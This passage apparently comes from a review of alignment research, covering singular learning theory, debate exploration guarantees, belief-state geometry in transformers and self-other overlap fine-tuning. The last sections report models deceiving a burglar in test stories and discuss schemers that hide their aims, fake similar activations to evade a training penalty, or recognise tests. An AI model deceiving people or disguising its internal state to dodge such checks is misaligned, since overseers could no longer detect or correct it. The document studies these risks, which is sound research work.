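A second experiment, closer to the problem of alignment, trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as properly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. Results on the left-out strings show which method it learned. Models trained on the original data got 31% of these strings right on average, and most had learned to count.

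Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that should raise λ for one method more than for the other, then added more like them. When they added strings that were almost nested, all 100 retrained models learned to count, and accuracy on the left-out strings fell to 0.4%. When they added strings with almost equal numbers of brackets, accuracy rose to about 50%. Both methods classify all the added strings correctly, so the new data changed how the models generalised without including any strings on which the methods disagree. The second set of strings had the predicted effect on accuracy, but not for the predicted reason. It should have raised λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both methods, and by much more for nesting. The susceptibilities describe very small changes in the data, and these changes may have been too large.

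*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested another prediction by retraining a model. The model, with 15 million parameters, learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which filled cells form an unbroken path from bottom to top. The overall susceptibility mainly reflected how well the model matched the density of the grids. When the researchers counted only the losses on cells that had to be filled for a path to exist, the measurement suggested that the model could learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. They retrained it on a larger share of sparse grids, and it learned to make connected paths faster. But they had to work out which cells mattered before the measurement was useful, and the equivalent step would be much harder for honesty.

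*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers during training, and they tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. This one learned from pairs of answers in which people or other models had marked the better one.

RM-Bench, a public benchmark, contains "easy" pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "hard" pairs in which the wrong one does, and "normal" pairs in which the styles match. Wang and colleagues measured how each training pair affected the losses on these three groups. They then asked for a reweighting that would make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and retrained it:

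| Test | Original accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal pairs | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model clearly relied less on style, but it did not become better at judging answers overall, and the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to report the gain. SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining, had earlier gained up to 13.2 points on hard pairs with a different model, so patterning is competitive but not obviously better. One advantage of patterning is that the weights can be inspected. For example, when the new model did worse on one group of safety questions, Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. The same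 weights also worked on related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model.

### What this could offer debate

Standard learning theory guarantees that training gets close to the best possible result only for convex problems, in which every path downhill leads to the lowest point. Debate training is far from convex, which is one reason UK AISI is interested in singular learning theory. The proposed way to get an exploration guarantee is to test whether a small addition to the training data would have an outsized effect on reward.

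In terms of susceptibilities, φ would be a debater's average reward and q′ would be debates that contain a particular kind of argument. In the earlier example, Bob never mentions the network connection that a company's monitor ignores. Adding 1% of ordinary debates to his training might raise his win rate by 0.1 percentage points, while adding 1% of debates in which someone mentions the connection might raise it by 20 points. That would mean Bob was close to a much better strategy that training had not reinforced.

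None of the experiments above tests this. The reward-model study comes closest, since it measured how individual training examples affect chosen losses in a fairly large model. But its training data was fixed, whereas debaters produce their own data, which changes as they improve. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on how reinforcement learning behaves under this kind of feedback.

The test also needs relevant candidate data. If none of the candidate debates mentions network connections, developers cannot measure the effect of mentioning them. A rival model could write such debates, but then developers could show the new argument to the judge instead. The test would be much more valuable if loosely related debates, such as ones about network security in general, also had a large measured effect.

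The test can also miss very rare arguments, because a susceptibility is a covariance over weights close to the trained ones. If Bob almost never makes the argument at any of those weights, his reward hardly varies with it, and the measured effect will be close to zero however good the argument is. UK AISI also lists showing that training has settled at a local minimum as a possible use of learning theory. This isn't enough either, since a debater that never tries the winning argument may still have settled at one. Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by applying the test to model organisms trained to avoid some arguments, where they know what is missing.

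### Doubts about the theory

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point and may never come near a large flat region. Wang and Murfet say the correspondence between the two "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", but they count their bracket experiment as evidence for it because ordinary training moved towards the solutions that the Bayesian calculation favoured.

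Much of the work doesn't need the hypothesis. Researchers can sample around whatever weights gradient descent has found and use the results to measure that model, without a theory of how training reached those weights. The objection is more serious when someone uses λ to predict which solution training will reach, because that is a claim about gradient descent itself.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a sympathetic but critical essay, argues that the theory's main result may not apply to real networks even if they were Bayesian. Watanabe's formula holds as the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. Modern networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula would become accurate only with exponentially many examples.

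The formula also depends on the landscape being exactly singular. Consider the loss

w⁴ + 0.0001w².

For |w| above 0.01, the first term is larger and the model behaves roughly as if λ were 1/4. Closer to zero, the second term is larger, so the true limiting value is 1/2, the same as for a regular model. A learner would need tens of millions of examples to detect the difference. Real networks are likely to have small imperfections like the second term, which substantially change the exact value of λ even when they make no practical difference.

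The essay argues that singular learning theory (SLT) fails in two cases. In a version of modular addition, a different theory predicts the free energy accurately, and the main term comes from how thousands of weights vary together rather than from a single flat region. The second case is factoring a large weight matrix into two smaller ones. SLT gives a neat answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, however, the singular values tend to shrink gradually. If the i-th value is i^(−0.4), the 1,000th is 6.3% of the first and the 2,000th is 4.8%, so there is no clear gap after which the remaining values can be treated as zero.

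The essay nevertheless praises the experiments, including Baker and colleagues' work on susceptibilities, and argues that they measure quantities from statistical physics that make sense without any singularity. This seems right, because the formula that turns a susceptibility into a covariance holds for any number of examples, and λ̂ is a usable measure of flatness even where it doesn't match the theoretical λ. But then tests such as retraining have to show that the measurements can be trusted, and a safety case can't treat them as certain just because Watanabe's theorem is proven.

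Sampling is the most practical worry. When Timaeus began, it wasn't sure that anyone could estimate these quantities in large enough models. In its review of 2024, Timaeus said it had scaled the main techniques to billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Baker and colleagues were more cautious the following year, calling the quality of the sampling their main limitation because successive samples are correlated and researchers don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results. Each component also needs its own set of samples, which takes a lot of compute in a large network.

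The 9-billion-parameter reward model is good evidence that the estimates can be useful at that size. Its weights also transferred to a model three times as large, which suggests a way to save computation. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger models and list difficulty with sampling as one possible reason. They also say that nobody has demonstrated susceptibility analysis at the scale of the strongest models.

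Sampling errors matter less when developers use the method to choose data, because they can retrain the model and see whether it improved. They can't check an exploration guarantee this way. If the sampler never moves the weights in the direction that would reveal a missing argument, the result looks the same as if no argument were missing.

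## Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics connects training data with a network's activations, whereas singular learning theory connects it with the shape of the loss landscape. Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Given the process that generates some data, researchers can use the theory to work out what information about the past a perfect predictor would need. They can then train a network on that data and check whether its activations hold the same information.

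A predictor loses no accuracy by discarding details of the past that make no difference to the future. Two histories belong to the same group, called a causal state, if every possible future has the same probability after either one. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes causal states as minimal sufficient statistics, meaning the least information needed for the best possible predictions.

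### Belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a machine with a set of internal states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Each token x has a matrix Tₓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and ends up in state j.

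Even an observer who knows these matrices has to work out which state the machine is in. Her belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. When she sees token x, she multiplies η by the matrix for x and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ).

Take a machine with two states, A and B. In state A it emits 0 in 90% of cases, and in state B it emits 1 in 90% of cases. After each token it switches state with a probability of 20%. The left half of this table is T₀ and the right half is T₁:

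| | Emit 0, go to A | Emit 0, go to B | Emit 1, go to A | Emit 1, go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| From B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The observer starts with η = (0.5, 0.5). If the first token is 0, then

ηT₀ = (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02, 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.08) = (0.37, 0.13).

The entries add up to 0.5, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). If the next token is 1, then

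ηT₁ = (0.74 × 0.08 + 0.26 × 0.18, 0.74 × 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.72) = (0.106, 0.202).

These add up to 0.308, the probability she had given to seeing a 1, and the new belief is (0.34, 0.66). If the same two tokens had arrived in the opposite order, her belief would have been (0.66, 0.34), so she can't find it just by counting them.

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. In this example, the probability of A lies between about 0.63 and 0.78 after a 0, and between 0.22 and 0.37 after a 1. After a 0, it lies between 0.63 and 0.70 if the token before it was a 1, and between 0.76 and 0.78 if that token was also a 0. Each earlier token splits every range again, leaving gaps, so the beliefs form a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale. With three hidden states, the beliefs are points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

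Belief states can contain more than the probabilities of the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that outputs 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. If an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle she started sees 01, the next digit is random and the one after it must be 0. If she sees 10, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 3/4.

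### A fractal in the activations

A recurrent network keeps only a summary of what it has read, so it has to carry the belief state forward to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it is less obvious that it needs to carry a belief state. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits the letter matching its current state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. The theory predicts that beliefs about this process form a fractal inside the triangle.

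They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. It had four layers, one attention head per layer and 64 activations per token in each layer. They ran it on every possible input of up to ten letters and calculated the correct belief state for each one. They then used linear regression to find the best map from the final layer's activations a to the beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c.

This is a linear probe with three outputs. When they plotted its results, the points formed the predicted fractal.

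Shai and colleagues checked that the regression had not created the pattern. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal vanished and the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the model's predictions improved.

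The Mess3 result is still not conclusive evidence that networks represent beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 a linear map converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back again. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

A second process in the 2024 study provides better evidence. It emits two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Different beliefs about this process can give the same probabilities for the next digit. The activations matched the arrangement of the belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the next-digit probabilities much less well (R² of 0.31). Shai and colleagues could find the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers, not by probing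 one layer at a time.

### How attention approximates the update

The 2024 experiments showed that transformers represent beliefs, but not how they compute them. The exact rule for updating beliefs goes through the tokens in order, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it copies from them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that attention heads carry out a parallel, constrained version of the update (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

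The two-state machine shows why adding up separate contributions gives only an approximation. A single 0 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.74, an increase of 0.24. A 0 one step earlier would, on its own, raise it by only 0.144, because the machine may have switched states since. Adding both increases to 0.5 gives 0.884 after two 0s. The exact probability is 0.777, because the two 0s provide overlapping evidence.

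Piotrowski and colleagues added the limits of attention to the equations for optimal prediction. This let them predict in detail which tokens the heads attend to and what the heads copy from them. A workshop version, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, describes intermediate fractals that differ from those of an optimal predictor but are closely related to them. The theory now predicts part of the mechanism as well as the information, which is an advance, but so far it covers only a simple family of HMMs.

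*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, like transformers, learn the predicted belief geometry. Some networks used far fewer dimensions than a list of probabilities over hidden states would need. "Quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics of these compact representations; the data came from ordinary random processes.

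### Splitting beliefs into parts

Ordinary text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five variables with three values each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A joint belief assigns a probability to each combination, which takes 242 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. If the variables remain independent given the tokens seen so far, a predictor can keep a separate belief about each variable, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

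*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about each process or joint beliefs about all of them. The training data came from five small processes run side by side, with a distinct token for every combination of their outputs, 432 in all. The tokens didn't show that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with a theoretical prediction of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. Each process also had its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Results were similar in larger models with enough room for all 242 dimensions of the full joint representation.

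The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so a predictor that keeps separate beliefs loses some information. The transformers still started out using about 10 dimensions, which they reached within a few hundred training steps, and they used more later if there was a lot of noise. This is encouraging for interpretability because researchers may be able to study a few dimensions at a time, but treating the parts as separate may leave out connections that matter for prediction.

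*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two simple agents that each take the other's output as input. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent can take three actions, a joint belief would need 26 numbers, while separate beliefs would need 10. In the paper's main experiment, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

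The researchers also replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence. This moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implied. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried, and merging some of the outputs could destroy the separation between the two beliefs. Like these sequences, a debate transcript comes from two players who respond to each other, but the agents here were machines whose probabilities the researchers had chosen.

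### From small networks to language models

Researchers tested each of the networks described so far on the same process it had trained on. A language model trains on text from many sources, so to predict well it should also learn to work out which source it is reading. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why models can pick up new patterns from a prompt.

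Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights. They prompted the models with 20,000-token strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 HMMs. They designed 30 of the HMMs for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. A model had to infer both the process and its current state from the string alone.

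The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. On later tokens, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of HMM, the activations contained clearly more information about beliefs than next-token probabilities could explain. Mess3 could not provide such evidence, and results for the remaining family were mixed. When the researchers replaced one belief with another, the models' output moved towards the predictions for the new belief, but inserting a random belief had no such effect.

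These are the best results so far in ordinary language models, but Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well. The changes in output could also come solely from the part of the belief that determines the next token, so the experiments could not establish whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. The strings of Fs and Qs used in the experiments are also very different from English.

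*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) is the main attempt on natural text. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind a web page, so Levinson had to search without labels. He grouped entries with related directions in a 16,384-entry sparse autoencoder trained on the open model Gemma-2-9B. He then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four states would form, and picked 13 for closer study.

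Such a shape can be misleading, because each entry may cover one patch of it while the model represents no mixture of states. Levinson therefore tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single entry did. It did in 5 of the 13 groups. He reports that it did in none of three comparison groups built from random entries, although one caption in the paper mentions an exception. With only three comparison groups, there is a 23% chance that all of them would fail even if random groups passed as often as the real ones.

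One of the five groups seemed to track grammatical person, such as "I" or "they". When Levinson steered the model along it, another model recognised the intended kind of text with a score of 0.419. The comparison groups scored up to 0.358, so this result adds little support. He calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require text whose hidden variables are known. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) introduces a way to produce such text by letting a variable with a chosen Markov structure influence natural-sounding passages.

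### What a prediction adds to a probe

Someone who builds a lie detector picks a concept, collects labelled examples and tests whether a probe can separate them. Computational mechanics predicts in advance which numbers will be in the activations, how many dimensions they will fill and which contexts will lie close together. Any of these predictions can fail. The experiment with five processes, for example, could have found 135 dimensions instead of 11. The labels come from the update rule, so nobody has to judge which examples count.

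The theory also gives a standard for when an explanation of behaviour is complete. If the explanation's states match the causal states, no further detail would improve its predictions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes this standard as a special case of causal abstraction, a more general framework for judging explanations.

But the theory doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the beliefs. The 2024 paper by Shai and colleagues cites a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process with two random digits but does not represent the beliefs linearly. Trained networks have represented them linearly in the experiments, but this is an empirical result and may not hold for every variable that matters.

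The biggest limitation is that researchers have to specify the process that generates the data, and nobody can do this for real text. Even a known process may have too many states. In chess, every position would count as a separate state, so a full list of beliefs would need far more dimensions than a model's activations have. The model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet predict what it would discard. Splitting beliefs into parts is one way to save space, but researchers would still need to know what the parts are.

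Real models also fall short of optimal prediction. The main model in Balcells and colleagues' study was typically about as accurate as a predictor that used only the last three to five tokens, although its activations seemed to contain more information than its output used. After training language models on prediction, developers train them for reward. The experiments here all concern prediction, so they do not show how well belief states survive reward training.

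### What a safety use would need

Safety is part of the motivation for this research. In an interview with the Astera Institute, which supports much of the work, the researchers point to mismatches between a model's outward behaviour and its internal processing. Developers would like to read from a model's internal state whether it believes it is being tested. If tests and real conversations tend to continue differently, tracking which one it is in would help a model predict what comes next. Researchers could then use the theory to work out how that belief should change with each new clue.

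To check this, researchers would need realistic text in which they know whether each conversation is a test and how the clues depend on that. They would have to show that changing the model's belief changes its behaviour, and not only its next word. They would also have to find something that an ordinary probe misses, since other researchers have already read and altered signals of test recognition without this theory.

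Reading such a belief would show developers how the model views its situation, but not whether the model is aligned. An aligned model and a scheming one could both be 90% sure that they are being tested. Debate may need a white-box check that a debater is not avoiding strong arguments, which would require a theory of how models choose actions.

A more ambitious use would be to look for activity that the theory can't explain. If the theory accounted for every dimension of the activations, an extra one would be suspicious. Current results are too imprecise for this, even in small networks. In the experiment with five processes, the 11 dimensions left 5% of the variation unexplained, and a rare behaviour could easily account for less than that.

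Nobody seems to have shown yet that computational mechanics is useful for safety. Simplex, which ran many of these experiments, listed rigorous safety benchmarks among its plans when it sought funding. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) claims direct implications for AI safety, but it contributes a theory of how to split a model of the world into modules. UK AISI has awarded a grant for the work on language models. A useful first test would be to plant a hidden variable in a model organism's training text, make the model's bad behaviour depend on that variable, and see whether researchers who know only the text can predict where to find the model's belief about it.

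## Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap is a way of changing a model's activations without first working out what they mean, whereas researchers who use computational mechanics try to predict what activations contain. In *Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu (2024) of AE Studio proposed training a model to make its activations more alike when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else, without making it worse at its tasks. He hoped this would make models less deceptive.

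The idea behind self-other overlap is that a liar has to treat herself and her listener differently. For example, a thief who knows that a painting is in the study will go there herself but send a rival to the kitchen. If a model handled "which room should I go to?" and "which room should I send Bob to?" in the same way, it would give the same answer to both. It would normally have no reason to mislead itself, so it would normally not mislead Bob either.

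### The analogy with empathy

Some regions of the brain respond similarly when a person picks up a glass and when they watch someone else do it. According to leading theories, empathy depends on this kind of overlap. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which "extraordinary altruists", such as people who gave a kidney to a stranger, had more overlap than others in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits had less overlap in response to pain, and separate research found them more likely to deceive.

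The analogy explains where the idea came from, but it is weak evidence that the method works. The studies compare different kinds of people, so they don't show that increasing a person's overlap would make them more honest. They also measured responses to pain and distress, whereas the experiments on language models compare activations for sentences about stealing. On a University of Vienna site, the researcher Pronizius explains that psychologists disagree about which levels of self-other distinction to separate, such as perceptual, motor, cognitive and emotional ones.

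Carauleanu accepts that his simple models have no human-like sense of self, and uses "self" and "other" as functional stand-ins. He also says it is an open problem to ensure that a word like "you" in a prompt activates the model's representation of itself.

### Training on pairs of prompts

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in who they are about. In one prompt, the model has the goal of stealing an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Both prompts stop before the answer.

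Carauleanu and colleagues ran the model on both prompts and recorded the combined output of the attention heads at one layer, such as layer 19 in Mistral-7B. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of N numbers:

D = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where a comes from the prompt about the model and b from the prompt about Bob. If there were only two numbers in each set, with a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2), the loss would be (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Fine-tuning then adjusts a small set of added weights to make D smaller. The researchers repeated this with many items and three wordings.

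The model never sees an honest answer during this training, or even learns which room the item is in, so any gain in honesty can't come from copying examples. But D is the same whether a moves towards b or b towards a, so the loss doesn't stop the model from treating itself the way it used to treat Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues mention self-deception as a possible problem and expect false beliefs to make a model perform worse, but their loss for language models had no term for performance.

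### The burglar test

The main test is a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is where. Both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks the model where it is. Carauleanu and colleagues counted the model as deceptive if it recommended the room with the cheap object. They fine-tuned five copies of each model and tested each copy on 250 versions of the story, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

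| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a prompt asking for honesty | After fine-tuning | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The reduction is large, and fine-tuning all the copies took only about 65 minutes on one chip. The two larger models probably lost a little ability, since their scores fell by at least twice the standard deviation between copies.

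Fine-tuning also reduced deception in variations on the story. When the researchers changed Bob's name, replaced "steal" with "want" or asked the model to "mention" a room, the average deception rate after fine-tuning was 12.4% for Mistral, 9.9% for Gemma and 0.75% for CalmeRys. In two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, the larger models almost stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time in the treasure hunt and 59.2% in the escape room.

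It isn't obvious that a trustworthy model should help a burglar find the most valuable thing in the house, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can change a model's answers than that it makes the model more trustworthy.

### Two agents and two landmarks

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that steers a blue agent. Only the blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the goal and which is a fake. A red agent therefore follows the blue one, and gets stuck if it reaches the fake. They trained one blue agent with a reward for luring the red agent to the fake and another without that reward.

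For the deceptive agent, the "self" input was its observation when the red agent was out of range, and the "other" input was the same observation with the red agent added nearby. This time, to preserve the agent's abilities, the loss also included the squared difference between its new velocity and its original one. After 10,000 more episodes, with the reward for luring still in place, the agent behaved much like the honest one. Average overlap also distinguished the two original agents, with 94% accuracy when averaged over 100 to 500 episodes and 100% over larger numbers.

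This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the deceptive agent has to change course when the red agent is near, while the honest one can ignore it. Training an agent to react less to others will remove this kind of deception, but it could also stop the agent from swerving to avoid a collision. Carauleanu agrees that these networks probably have no rich representations of self and other, and that rewarding the agent for not deceiving would work as well here. He expects his method to be better when people can't trust the model's behaviour, or can't specify what they want well enough to reward it.

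### Results since 2024

Little evidence has appeared since. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same experiments. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication, successful or not. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the work under character training and persona steering, alongside other attempts to shape how a model behaves.

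The closest thing to a second test is the workshop version of the 2024 paper, in which Carauleanu and colleagues used a different loss. To save computing power, they trained the model to produce more similar output probabilities for the two prompts, rather than more similar activations. Mistral's deception rate in the burglar test fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, about as low as with the other loss. In the new stories, deception fell to 57.8% in the treasure hunt but stayed at 94.6% in the escape room. For this model, at least, the reduction does not seem to transfer reliably to new stories.

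### Access without understanding

Most white-box methods in earlier sections use internal access to learn something about the model. Self-other overlap needs access to activations and permission to change the weights, but nobody has to know what the activations mean. *Self-Other Overlap* presents this as an advantage because developers could use the method without waiting for interpretability to succeed. Unlike a probe, the method also doesn't need labelled lies. A researcher can write a pair of prompts without knowing the right answer to either.

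When the deception rate falls, researchers don't know what has changed inside the model. They can only observe its behaviour on a set of prompts, so the usual limits of behavioural evidence apply.

### What the models learned

In all the burglar, treasure and escape stories, the honest answer is the room with the valuable object, so a model that had learned only to name that room would get a perfect score. Transfer to new stories shows that the larger models did not just memorise the wording, but they could still have learned this shortcut.

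Some of Mistral's answers after fine-tuning make the shortcut more plausible. In one, it correctly sent Bob to the dining room, then added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." The answer counts as honest, but the explanation sounds as if the model is still reasoning about deception.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes deceptive answers from the mechanisms that produce them, and changes prompts to investigate the causes. Here, it would help to change the prompt so that Bob asks where the plastic fork is. An honest model would send him to the bedroom, where the fork is, but a model that always named the valuable object's room would not. A model that had confused Bob's wishes with its own might also send him to the valuable object's room.

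### Telling itself from others

A useful assistant can't treat itself and its user as the same person. If the user wants coffee, the assistant should bring it to the user. It should also give different answers when asked whether it has a biological body and whether the user has one.

Carauleanu accepts that the language-model version of the method probably damages some useful distinctions, because its loss has no term for performance. He intends the full method to remove only the distinctions that a model doesn't need in order to perform well. The model would still distinguish its own body from the user's, for example, but would be as truthful with the user about its values as with itself.

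Carauleanu and colleagues checked for damage with a story in which the model and Bob find the same kind of object in different rooms, and the model has to answer where Bob thinks it is. After fine-tuning, Mistral and Gemma were always right, and CalmeRys, which had the lowest deception rate, was right 95.2% of the time. These results are only mildly reassuring because the test is easy. The prompt includes the room where Bob saw the object, so a model can answer by repeating it. The test also doesn't involve recommendations, so a model whose training affected only its recommendations would pass.

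### Whether overlap is the cause

If greater overlap makes models honest, overlap and honesty should increase together. To measure overlap after training, Carauleanu and colleagues averaged the distance between "self" and "other" activations over all the MLP layers. This average distance fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys, but did not change in Gemma, although Gemma's deception rate fell from 100% to 9.4%. They then measured the distance in Gemma's attention layers and found a fall of about 30%. The attention layers may give a better measure for Gemma, but the researchers chose them after the first measure failed to show the expected effect.

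The workshop experiment makes the role of the activations even less clear. Training on Mistral's outputs reduced the internal distance by 56%, twice as much as training on its activations did, but deception ended up at about the same level with both methods. White-box access may therefore not have been necessary in this case.

The distance can also shrink without removing what a model needs to deceive. The loss compares only what the attention heads add to each token's vector at one layer. If the vectors for the two prompts already differ before that layer and the heads add the same numbers to both, that difference remains, and later layers can use it. This may be why the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob, but it would also let them keep treating him differently.

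To test whether the contrast between self and other matters, researchers could run the same training on pairs of prompts about two other people, such as Alice and Bob. If deception fell just as much, something other than self-other overlap would have to explain the drop. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their fine-tuned language models only with the original models, with and without a prompt asking for honesty.

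### Models that behave well in training

Carauleanu's main concern is a capable model that behaves well in training because it is hiding its aims. Suppose an aligned model and such a schemer both earn a reward of 10, and the overlap loss subtracts 1 from the aligned model's score and 3 from the schemer's. The aligned model then scores 9 and the schemer 7, so training can favour the aligned model even though the two behave identically.

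A critic whom Carauleanu quotes expects a capable model to get around this by making its activations look similar while reaching different decisions some other way. In the example, a schemer that cut its penalty from 3 to 1 would have an equal score again. Developers face the same problem when they train against a probe. Carauleanu replies that if the reward roughly matches what people want, an aligned model can do well on both terms, so there is less incentive to find an evasive solution. He concedes that nobody can guarantee such a reward.

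No published experiment tests this use. A schemer might give no deceptive answers in training either before or after the method is applied, so the measure in the burglar test couldn't show whether the method had worked. To test this use, researchers would need a model organism whose hidden aim they already knew. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest sleeper agents, which conceal their intent over long periods, as a future test.
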